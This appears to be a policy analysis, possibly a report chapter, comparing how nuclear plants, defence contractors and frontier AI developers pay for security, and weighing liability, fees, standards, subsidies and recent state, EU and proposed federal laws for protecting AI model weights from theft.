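In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed relaxing its security rules. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would drop the minimum of ten armed responders per plant, cut tactical drills from four a year to two, and let owners rely partly on police, or wholly with the commission's approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, argued in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the current rules reflect past threats and technologies. According to the proposal, for instance,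 modern sensors can detect intruders better than a guard can under the lighting that the rules now require.

The NRC expects the proposal to save $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry. This total includes savings from changes to drug testing and averages about half a million dollars per reactor across 95 reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), says the aim is simply to save owners money.

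By a rough calculation, even a small increase in risk would cancel the savings. Farmer cites a study by Sandia National Laboratories of an extreme accident near Philadelphia that would cost about $200 billion and kill 75,000 people within a year. If the changes raised the yearly chance of such a disaster by 1 in 4,000 across all American plants, the expected damage would equal the savings, even without counting the deaths. Nobody can measure a change that small from the record of attacks, so the decision depends on judgement about the defences.

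The NRC's proposal would reduce owners' duties to protect against sabotage but increase their duty to prevent the theft of certain nuclear fuels that terrorists could use in a weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomes the stronger protection against theft.

### Firms cleared for classified work

A defence contractor that needs classified information must follow 32 CFR Part 117, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor its entry to the programme. The company must appoint a senior manager who is accountable for security, a facility security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. It must keep classified material in approved storage, limit access to cleared people who need it, report suspicious contacts and inspect its own security arrangements. It must also disclose foreign ownership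 or influence, and the government can require changes to the company's governance before granting a clearance.

The government pays for background investigations of contractors' staff and inspects the companies. Contractors pay for their own guards, secure rooms and security staff, but they can often recover this money. Part 31 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets them charge the government for reasonable costs that belong to government work. The rules have long listed guards' wages and the expense of meeting military security requirements among the costs a contractor may charge.

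How much of its security spending a defence contractor recovers depends on its contracts. In an invented example, a company spends $10 million a year on general security, spreads that cost evenly over all its sales and makes 80% of those sales under contracts that reimburse its costs. The government repays $8 million. Under a fixed-price contract, the company has to include an estimate of its security costs in its bid. If the estimate is too low, or if the company lowers its bid to compete with a rival that has weaker security, it covers the difference itself.

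When the government reimburses a company's security spending, the company has little reason to neglect security but also much less reason to economise on it. The government therefore has to check that each expense was reasonable, which requires auditors and detailed accounts that a purely commercial company does not keep.

### The dispute over CMMC

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to a much larger group of companies, which hold unclassified information about defence contracts. Foreign spies can learn a great deal from them. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) describes how Chinese attackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter by entering through less secure firms in the supply chain.

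For years, the Defense Department had required many of these firms to protect their computers but mostly relied on their word that they had. CMMC adds checks. The table gives the estimates in the department's 2024 rule, which it began applying to contracts in November 2025.

| CMMC level | Requirements | Who checks | Estimated cost to a small company | Estimated cost to a larger company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
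| 1 | 15 basic measures | The company itself | About $6,000 a year | About $4,000 a year |
| 2, with outside certification | 110 measures | A private assessor, every three years | About $105,000 per three-year cycle | About $118,000 per three-year cycle |
| 3 | 24 further measures against advanced attackers | Government assessors | $2.7 million at first, then $490,000 a year, plus assessment | $21.1 million at first, then $4.1 million a year, plus assessment |

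The department estimated total costs of about $4 billion a year for companies and about $10 million a year for the government. It expected more than 76,000 companies to need outside certification at level 2.

These estimates leave out the cost of the level 1 and level 2 measures. The department reasoned that contracts already required the measures, so CMMC added only the cost of proving compliance. That correctly describes what the rule changed, but a company that had never fully complied would now have to pay for both the measures and the certificate. Many small suppliers complained that the measures were the larger expense.

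The dispute is also about reimbursement. The department told contractors early on that they could treat certification as an allowable cost. This helps a large contractor with many cost-reimbursement contracts. A small machine shop that sells parts at a fixed price has to pay for the certificate before it can win the work, and may lose the bid anyway. If only a tenth of its sales came from cost-reimbursement contracts, and it spread the $105,000 over all its sales, it would recover $10,500 directly. It would have to raise prices to recover the rest, or absorb it.

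The official split of $4 billion and $10 million therefore shows only who pays first. If most suppliers raise their prices, the taxpayer bears much of the cost. If some stop selling to the military instead, the government is worse off because it has fewer suppliers to choose from.

### How the two systems compare

| | Nuclear plants | Defence contractors | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
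| Who sets the threat level | The NRC, with advice from intelligence agencies | The government, mostly by prescribing measures instead of defining an attack | Each developer, in its own safety policy |
| Who pays | The owner, and electricity customers where prices can rise | The contractor at first, then the government to the extent that contracts cover the cost | The developer, and its customers where prices can rise |
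| Who verifies | NRC inspectors, with owners due to run the mock attacks by 2028 | Government inspectors for classified work; the company, a private assessor or the government for CMMC | Mostly the developer, with occasional outside reviews |
| What happens beyond the defined threat | Police and the military respond, and the Price-Anderson scheme compensates victims | Counter-intelligence agencies respond, and the state bears most of the military loss | There is no defined threat, and victims bear most of the loss |

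Who pays affects the other three choices. Reactor owners pay to defend against a more demanding threat, so they have reason to argue for a weaker one and for gentler tests. Lyman recounts that before 2001 owners proposed running their own mock attacks, and that the NRC was moving towards agreeing until the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. CorpWatch describes a related conflict, in which the company hired to stage the mock attacks also supplied the guards at half the plants. A contractor whose costs the government repays has less reason to resist strict rules, but it may welcome expensive rules that protect nothing.

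### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers can't recover costs the way contractors do, because they sell mainly to businesses and the public. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a developer's revenue came from cost-reimbursement contracts. If the developer spread the $7.9 billion cost of deterring a state under class I over all its sales, the government would repay $158 million. Even that may be too high, since a government that buys access to a model at an ordinary commercial price does not reimburse costs.

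A developer could try to charge its commercial customers more for its models, but if it acted alone, it would lose customers to cheaper rivals. If every developer had the same security duty, prices could rise across the industry, and the people who benefit from the models would pay for guarding them. Farmer notes that regulators have traditionally let electric utilities recover the cost of reliable service through their rates, but nobody sets prices for AI in this way.

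The cost might also be much heavier for AI companies than for reactors. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he says the estimate is not well calibrated. The nuclear figure is 7% of the cost of generating power. The two shares do not measure quite the same thing, but a rule that takes a third of a company's budget could drive it out of business even if it could afford one that takes 7%.

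A design basis threat for AI would define which attackers developers must defend against and leave the rest to the government. Following the NRC's 2003 standard, developers could be responsible for attackers up to the strongest that a private security team can reasonably be expected to stop. On RAND's scale, that would mean at least SL3 and perhaps SL4. *America's Endangered AI* (Heiding and Inglis, 2026) similarly proposes a single binding set of minimum controls for frontier developers, modelled partly on nuclear security. It would also make some of these controls a condition of federal contracts and reduce liability for companies that adopt them. Reduced liability costs the taxpayer nothing, but victims of a theft could recover less compensation.

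The comparison with nuclear plants fails because a reactor's guards only have to hold out until police or soldiers arrive, whereas help that arrives after a thief has copied a model's weights is too late. Government protection against the strongest attackers would therefore have to be in place before an attack, inside or around the developer's own systems.

Costs are also harder to divide for AI developers than for nuclear plants. A fence built to stop criminals does little against an air force, so a reactor owner can pay for the fence and leave air defence to the government. But a limit on how much data can leave a building hinders both criminals and states. In the invented example, the developer would pay the $700 million needed to keep criminals out and the government would pay the further $7.2 billion. In practice, the developer could describe almost any improvement as a defence against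 states and ask the government to pay for it.

### The case for public funding or protection

The government can do some things that a company can't do at any price. Farmer lists intelligence gathering, research and law enforcement (including employee screening) as areas where the government is likely to have a cost advantage. Ladish adds testing, because state hackers are better than the best commercial testers and can use methods that would be illegal for a company, such as planting a spy among the staff. Passing a commercial test therefore doesn't show whether a developer could stop a state.

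Intelligence is also the clearest public good on this list. Once an agency knows how a foreign service breaks into AI companies, telling a fifth developer costs little more than telling the first. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes classified briefings for developers and tailored security services like those the Department of Energy provides to electricity companies. If developers had to buy such information, some would go without it and the government would save almost nothing.

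The argument over who should pay for buildings and guards depends on who benefits. In the invented example, spending a further $7.2 billion would prevent about $27 billion a year in expected losses. The developer would bear $2.7 billion of those losses, and other people would bear the rest. If the developer will not spend the money and nobody makes it do so, the public could pay up to $24.3 billion without leaving other people worse off.

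The government also affects how likely an attack is. Its export controls may give a rival state more reason to steal AI secrets, though its threats of retaliation may deter theft. Heiding and Inglis want the government to announce that large-scale theft of AI secrets will lead to sanctions, prosecutions and, if necessary, cyber operations against the attacker. A company cannot make such a threat, and it does not set the foreign policy that might make it a target.

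### The case against

If the government paid the whole $7.2 billion, the developer would gain $2.7 billion a year from security it had not bought. This would be a subsidy to the owners of a very rich company. The government could avoid it by paying only $4.5 billion, since the developer would break even if it contributed the other $2.7 billion. But the developer knows better than the government how much a theft would cost it. If it claimed $5 billion instead of $10 billion, it could justify contributing only $1.35 billion.

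Free protection would also encourage careless choices. Suppose that keeping the weights at one more data centre would save the developer $200 million a year in computing costs but add $500 million to the cost of guarding them (both figures are invented). A developer that paid for its own security would not use the extra data centre, but one whose security was paid for by the government would, leaving the country $300 million worse off. Farmer warns of moral hazard even without insurance, if businesses expect the government to compensate them for major losses from an attack.

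Public funding for security can lead a developer to build a model that is not worth building. Suppose a model would earn its developer $5 billion a year before security costs, and customers would value it at $1 billion a year more than they pay for it. If protecting it costs $7.9 billion a year, the country loses $1.9 billion a year. The developer would train the model only if someone else paid for the protection. If customers gained $10 billion a year instead, the model would be worth protecting, but the developer would still lose money by paying for the protection itself. The case for public money is therefore strongest for models that mostly benefit people other than the developer, though those benefits are as hard to measure as the harms.

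The objection about independence is that a developer that relies on the government to guard its weights and vet its staff may find it hard to refuse the government's requests, regardless of who pays. Ladish supports heavy government involvement but worries about the state gaining exclusive control over a very powerful technology. Contractor rules would cause more immediate difficulties. Clearing foreign staff would be a problem, and a company with foreign investors might have to change its governance.

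Government protection is not always good either. Ladish points out that Chinese attackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, and that attackers have also broken into the NSA and the FBI. He thinks most of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies, which can pay them more than the government.

These objections are strongest against paying for a developer's buildings and guards, and weakest against intelligence, vetting and testing, where the government has a real advantage and the cost is modest. If the government builds secure facilities, as Nevo proposes, it could charge developers rent. In the invented example, a rent of $2.7 billion a year would recover the developer's whole private benefit and leave taxpayers to pay $4.5 billion. Charging extra for each additional site would also give the developer a reason to keep its weights in fewer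 places.

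## Policies that make developers bear the outside cost of weak security

Public money reduces what a developer pays to protect its model weights. A government can also make weak security more expensive for the developer, so that the developer takes account of losses to others that it would otherwise ignore. Economists call this internalising an externality.

The calculations below use the invented example with v = 0.8 and a class I breach function. A theft costs the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. With no policy in place, the developer spends $390 million a year on security, while the social optimum is $1.45 billion.

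### Liability

Liability works through the threat of having to pay after a theft. Suppose the courts would make the developer pay $20 billion of the $90 billion external loss, so that a theft would cost it $30 billion in all. Its potential loss L rises from $3 billion to $9 billion, and its best budget becomes

z = [√(αvL) − 1]/α = (√72 − 1) × $100 million ≈ $749 million

This closes only a third of the gap in spending but achieves about three-quarters of the benefit, because the first extra dollars prevent the most theft. The total of security spending and everyone's expected losses falls from $5.3 billion a year to $3.6 billion, compared with $3 billion at the social optimum.

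The threat of a lawsuit is weak if the developer can't pay or the victims can't trace their harm to the theft. The usual remedy for a low chance of being sued is to multiply the damages. In the earlier example, where victims recover 7.5% of their losses on average, courts would have to award about $1.2 trillion, which no developer could pay.

The $749 million figure is also based on strict liability, under which the developer pays no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. If the courts regard $1.45 billion a year as enough, a developer that spends this much bears a total cost of about $1.6 billion a year, including its own remaining losses. If it spends less and risks a $20 billion judgment, its lowest possible total cost is also about $1.6 billion a year. With a $21 billion judgment, meeting the standard is clearly cheaper.

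A negligence rule can therefore lead a developer to spend the socially optimal amount on security, even if it could pay for only a fraction of the harm. However, the court has to know what that amount is. If it accepted $1 billion as enough, the developer would spend no more than that, even if the optimum were higher.

### A fee on risk

The developer pays a fee before anything goes wrong. If the yearly fee equals the expected external loss, the developer will spend the socially optimal amount on security, as with the government insurance fee described earlier.

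The regulator doesn't need an exact estimate. If it estimated the chance of theft at half its true value at every level of security, the developer would spend $1.05 billion, and society would be about $140 million a year worse off than at the optimum. If it estimated the chance at twice its true value, the developer would spend $2.04 billion, and society would be about $160 million a year worse off.

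It matters much more that the fee falls when security improves, so a real fee would have to be based on something an inspector can observe, such as a RAND security level. The developer would then spend its security budget on whatever the inspector measures.

### Minimum standards

A minimum standard requires certain measures, or a certain level of protection, regardless of how much the developer itself stands to lose. Enforcing it doesn't require tracing harm back to a theft, but the regulator has to set the standard, check that developers meet it, and make falling short more expensive than complying.

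In the invented example, a developer that ignored a standard set at the social optimum would save about $724 million a year. If inspectors had a one-in-four chance of noticing, the penalty would have to exceed $2.9 billion to deter the developer.

Pym and colleagues use their model of attackers to argue for compulsory minimum spending on security, and cite the Conficker worm as an example of what happens without a minimum. Conficker infected between 9 million and 15 million computers at its peak in early 2009. It did little harm to the machines it infected but used them to attack others, so many offices found that removing it cost more than living with it. Nearly four years after its release, 1.7 million machines were still infected. More advice would have achieved little, because leaving the worm in place was in those offices' own interest.

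Pym and colleagues also quote the opposing view, from a briefing for the British Parliament, that regulation "will always lag behind developments in technology" and would be hard to monitor. Both problems are serious in regulating AI developers, whose systems change every few months.

### Subsidies

A government could instead pay part of the cost of security. To get the developer to spend the socially optimal amount, it would have to pay 90 cents of every dollar, because nine-tenths of the benefit goes to other people. Taxpayers would pay $1.3 billion a year, and the developer would pay $145 million, less than it spends now.

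Subsidising only the spending above $390 million would cut the public cost to about $950 million. But the government would need to know what the developer would have spent anyway, and the developer would have reason to understate it.

### Disclosure and audits

A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish its security practices, and an audit has an outsider check them. Neither makes weak security more expensive for the developer unless somebody acts on the information.

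Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way this can happen in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, and the mechanism depends on recruits being able to see and compare practices, which they can rarely do with how developers protect model weights.

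Published policies often reveal little about a developer's security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds that developers are generally vague about which security measures they would add for riskier models, and when. An auditor with access to the systems could learn more.

### Conditions on training or release

A government could also forbid a developer to train or release a model until its security is good enough. The delay can cost the developer far more than a fine. If being ahead earns it an extra $2.5 billion a month, as in an earlier calculation, a six-week delay would cost it about $3.5 billion. That is more than three times the extra $1.06 billion a year it would have to spend on security to move from its own optimum to society's.

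Amodei has discussed slowing AI development either by limiting the computing power used for AI research or by blocking models that lack matching safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei prefers blocking models because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A developer can get a blocked model released sooner by improving its safeguards, but a limit on computing power applies however safe the developer's models are.

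A security condition meant to prevent theft has to apply before training, because a check before release may come months too late. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stronger protection for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model. At a minimum, this protection would have to stop OC4 attackers, the leading state-backed groups.

Anthropic has imposed a version of this on itself. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to at least January 2027, partly to improve the security of its weights. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors can tolerate such delays, because Anthropic made several other announcements that day and investors may have expected rules that would also slow its rivals.

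### Choosing between liability, prices and rules

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risk and the cost of reducing it. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, or when they would probably not be sued for it.

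For model theft, the last two points strongly favour regulation, for the reasons already given. Developers know their own systems best, which favours liability, but a regulator could narrow the gap in knowledge by inspecting those systems. Liability also saves administrative costs, but the saving is small with only a handful of companies to inspect.

Shavell recommends using both rules and liability. Rules can address harm that lawsuits would miss, while liability encourages precautions the regulator never thought of. This only works if compliance doesn't automatically excuse a company from liability. Suppose the standard requires $500 million of security and the developer is strictly liable for $20 billion. The developer spends $500 million if compliance protects it from lawsuits and $749 million if it doesn't.

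The other paper, *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), is by Martin Weitzman, whose later work on climate catastrophes appeared earlier. It asks whether a regulator that is unsure of companies' costs should set a price and let them choose the quantity, or fix the quantity directly. Weitzman's approximate formula for the advantage of a price is

σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

where σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about marginal cost. C″ is how steeply marginal cost rises with the quantity, and B″, which is zero or negative, is how steeply marginal benefit falls. A price is better when marginal cost changes faster than marginal benefit. Otherwise a fixed quantity is safer.

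If the quantity is the reduction in the yearly chance of theft, each percentage point in the invented example is worth $1 billion to a risk-neutral society, whether the chance falls from 10% to 9% or from 2% to 1%. The marginal benefit is therefore constant, so B″ is zero and the formula favours a price over a fixed limit. A larger possible harm raises the right price but is not in itself a reason to prefer a fixed limit.

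Suppose halving the chance of a breach costs either $50 million or $200 million. The developer knows which, but the regulator thinks each is equally likely. With the right fee, security costs plus losses average $3.16 billion a year. With the best fixed limit, a 1.7% yearly chance of theft, the average is $3.34 billion. The fee saves about $180 million a year because the developer can adjust its security to the true cost.

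Two features of model theft weaken the case for a price. First, a price has this advantage only if the regulator can observe the chance of theft. If the regulator can inspect only particular measures, a fee based on those measures is much less flexible. Second, a state that responds to security creates a threshold. In the earlier example, the state gives up when each attempt has less than about a 1% chance of success, but at 2% it keeps trying and succeeds 51% of the time. A price that led the developer to stop at 2% would miss most of the benefit, so a fixed standard is safer in this case.

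For a risk that is rare, huge and hard to measure, the two papers together support a minimum standard as the foundation, supplemented by negligence liability. A fee would become more attractive if testers could reliably estimate the chance of theft.

The table compares the instruments on four practical tests. A "rival" is another developer with a similar model that a thief could steal instead.

| Instrument | A firm that cannot pay | An unobservable breach probability | An unprotected rival | A rival abroad |
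|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Strict liability loses force above the firm's wealth; negligence does better | Courts need evidence only after a theft, but may never get it | Weakest against a rival with few assets | Works only if courts can reach its assets |
| Risk fee | Works if the firm can afford the yearly fee | Fails unless inspectors find a good substitute | Works if every developer pays | Works only through access to the home market |
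| Minimum standard | Works, because the firm spends before any theft | Inspectors can check measures, which may not stop thieves | Works best, because it acts on the least secure first | Works only through access to the home market |
| Subsidy | Works | Pays for spending, which may not buy protection | Works only if the rival accepts it | Works only if the foreign government pays |
| Disclosure and audit | Adds little by itself | Audits supply some of the missing evidence | Exposes the weakness but may not fix it | Works only through access to the home market |
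| Conditions on training or release | Works, because delay is costly before any theft | Someone must judge whether security is adequate | Works if the condition covers every comparable model | Can block local release but not foreign training |

Liability and fees leave each developer to decide how secure to be, and one may decide badly. A common standard could also lead hesitant developers to invest in security.

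No domestic policy works well against a foreign rival. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the best Chinese models have historically lagged by six months to a year, but that two recent ones are competitive on some tasks. Once a foreign company publishes an equivalent model, protecting the domestic one prevents little further misuse.

A security rule does at least help to preserve a national lead, which many other safety rules don't. Suppose domestic developers are six months ahead and a rule costs them one month but makes theft impossible. If a theft would wipe out the lead, the rule preserves more of it on average when the chance of theft without the rule is above 17%. (The figures are invented.)

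### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a disclosure law. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach a list of subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from insiders and outsiders.

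The law does not specify how secure the weights must be, so a developer that promised to stop only amateurs could comply with this part of it. Because breaking a promise is a violation, a cautious company has some reason to promise little. Developers may also withhold details to protect their security if they describe and justify what they left out and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft causes death, injury, or harm that meets the law's definition of a catastrophe. That definition requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage, and it covers only certain kinds of misuse. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent danger to life. If a foreign intelligence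 service copied the best American model and used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule.

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The new maximum is less than 0.1% of the extra $1.06 billion in the invented example. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Under the final law, developers only have to describe how they use third parties.

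The New York legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. ARI, an American advocacy group, says in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the original bill required reasonable cybersecurity protections and forbade the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, much closer to California's law. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from The Paypers, reports that large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

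Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits cost money and make a broken promise easier to discover, but they check a developer against its own framework and do not make a weak framework stronger. Amodei describes all three state laws as transparency legislation in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

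Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 explains how to comply. Developers that sign it set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. They protect the weights until they delete or publish them, and they report serious breaches, including theft of the weights, within five days. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

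The word "adequate" gives the regulator much discretion, and a company can choose a modest goal and defend it. But the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical developer with $50 billion of revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. If falling short saved the developer $724 million, complying would be cheaper whenever the chance of the maximum fine was above about one-half.

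Therefore, only the European rule directly requires the developer to buy security. The state laws mostly require it to publish frameworks, file reports, and keep its own promises. Their indirect effect could be larger than the effect of their fines, because a victim could use the published frameworks to show that a developer did less than its competitors.

### Proposals for a federal law

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29 to police themselves, but no new law or real enforcement followed. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress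 in January 2027 and want a bill, though the White House may resist it.

Amodei's June proposal would require developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards for their weights, regularly hire people to attack their systems, and work with the government against major threats. The government could also block a model that independent testing found too dangerous.

The November plan has five principles, which Parekh summarises:

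- Developers would assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block models that lacked matching gains in safety and security.

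The first and third principles would mainly produce information. The second and fifth could greatly change a developer's costs, because weak security could delay it by months. The waiting period would give the developer time to improve its defences but would not reward it for doing so. The plan's effect on weight security would therefore depend on how the law defined a matching gain in security. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal standards centre decide when a pause is justified.

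Amodei would also keep existing liability, so companies would pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they followed the new rules. States could pass stricter laws in most areas. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, agrees with both points. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls liability a vital tool that is not enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up", much as Shavell's analysis suggests. But he considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", so a law that only copied them would not satisfy him.

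### Capture, paperwork and smaller companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of many small custom models can't. A hypothetical compliance bill of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 10% for one with $500 million.

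The plan partly avoids this objection, because Parekh describes it as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. If Congress kept that limit, the plan would not cover a firm that adapts a modest model for a few business customers. The objection is stronger for a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would face the full cost before it had much revenue.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's first essay, from September. He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should write its own rules, especially since he thinks Anthropic is winning the race.

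A security standard's cost to the companies that wrote it is one sign of whether it serves their interests. Outside assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so a standard at that level would cost them comparatively little and mainly burden less secure rivals. A requirement to stop leading state-backed groups would be expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic too. Regulatory capture can also weaken a rule, as when nuclear reactor owners argued for a milder definition of the threat they had to defend against.

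A standard can also lead developers to spend money on compliance that doesn't improve security. Suppose a developer has a fixed security budget of $390 million, perhaps because it can't hire more specialists quickly, and spends $150 million of it on compliance documents that don't stop attackers. The chance that an attack succeeds rises from 16% to 24%. A regulator can reduce this risk by having skilled attackers test the defences, as Amodei's June proposal would require developers to do, and by replacing measures that the tests show to be useless. But governments struggle to recruit the experts needed for these tests, and an outside team may be too lenient with a developer because it wants to be hired again.

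Exemptions for smaller companies can leave dangerous models poorly protected. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Revenue is a poor measure of that risk. A company with $400 million of revenue and a leading model would escape most of SB 53, and a thief would have reason to target it over a better-defended competitor. Training compute is a better measure, but it can miss a capable model that took little computation to train. SB 53 requires a state agency to review its definitions of covered models and companies every year, starting by January 2027.

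A rule based on what a model can do would cover a small developer whose model is as dangerous as a large developer's, and would exempt firms whose models add little to what anyone can already download. The government could require the same protection from the small developer but limit its burden by sharing the cost or letting it keep its weights in a secure facility run by someone else.
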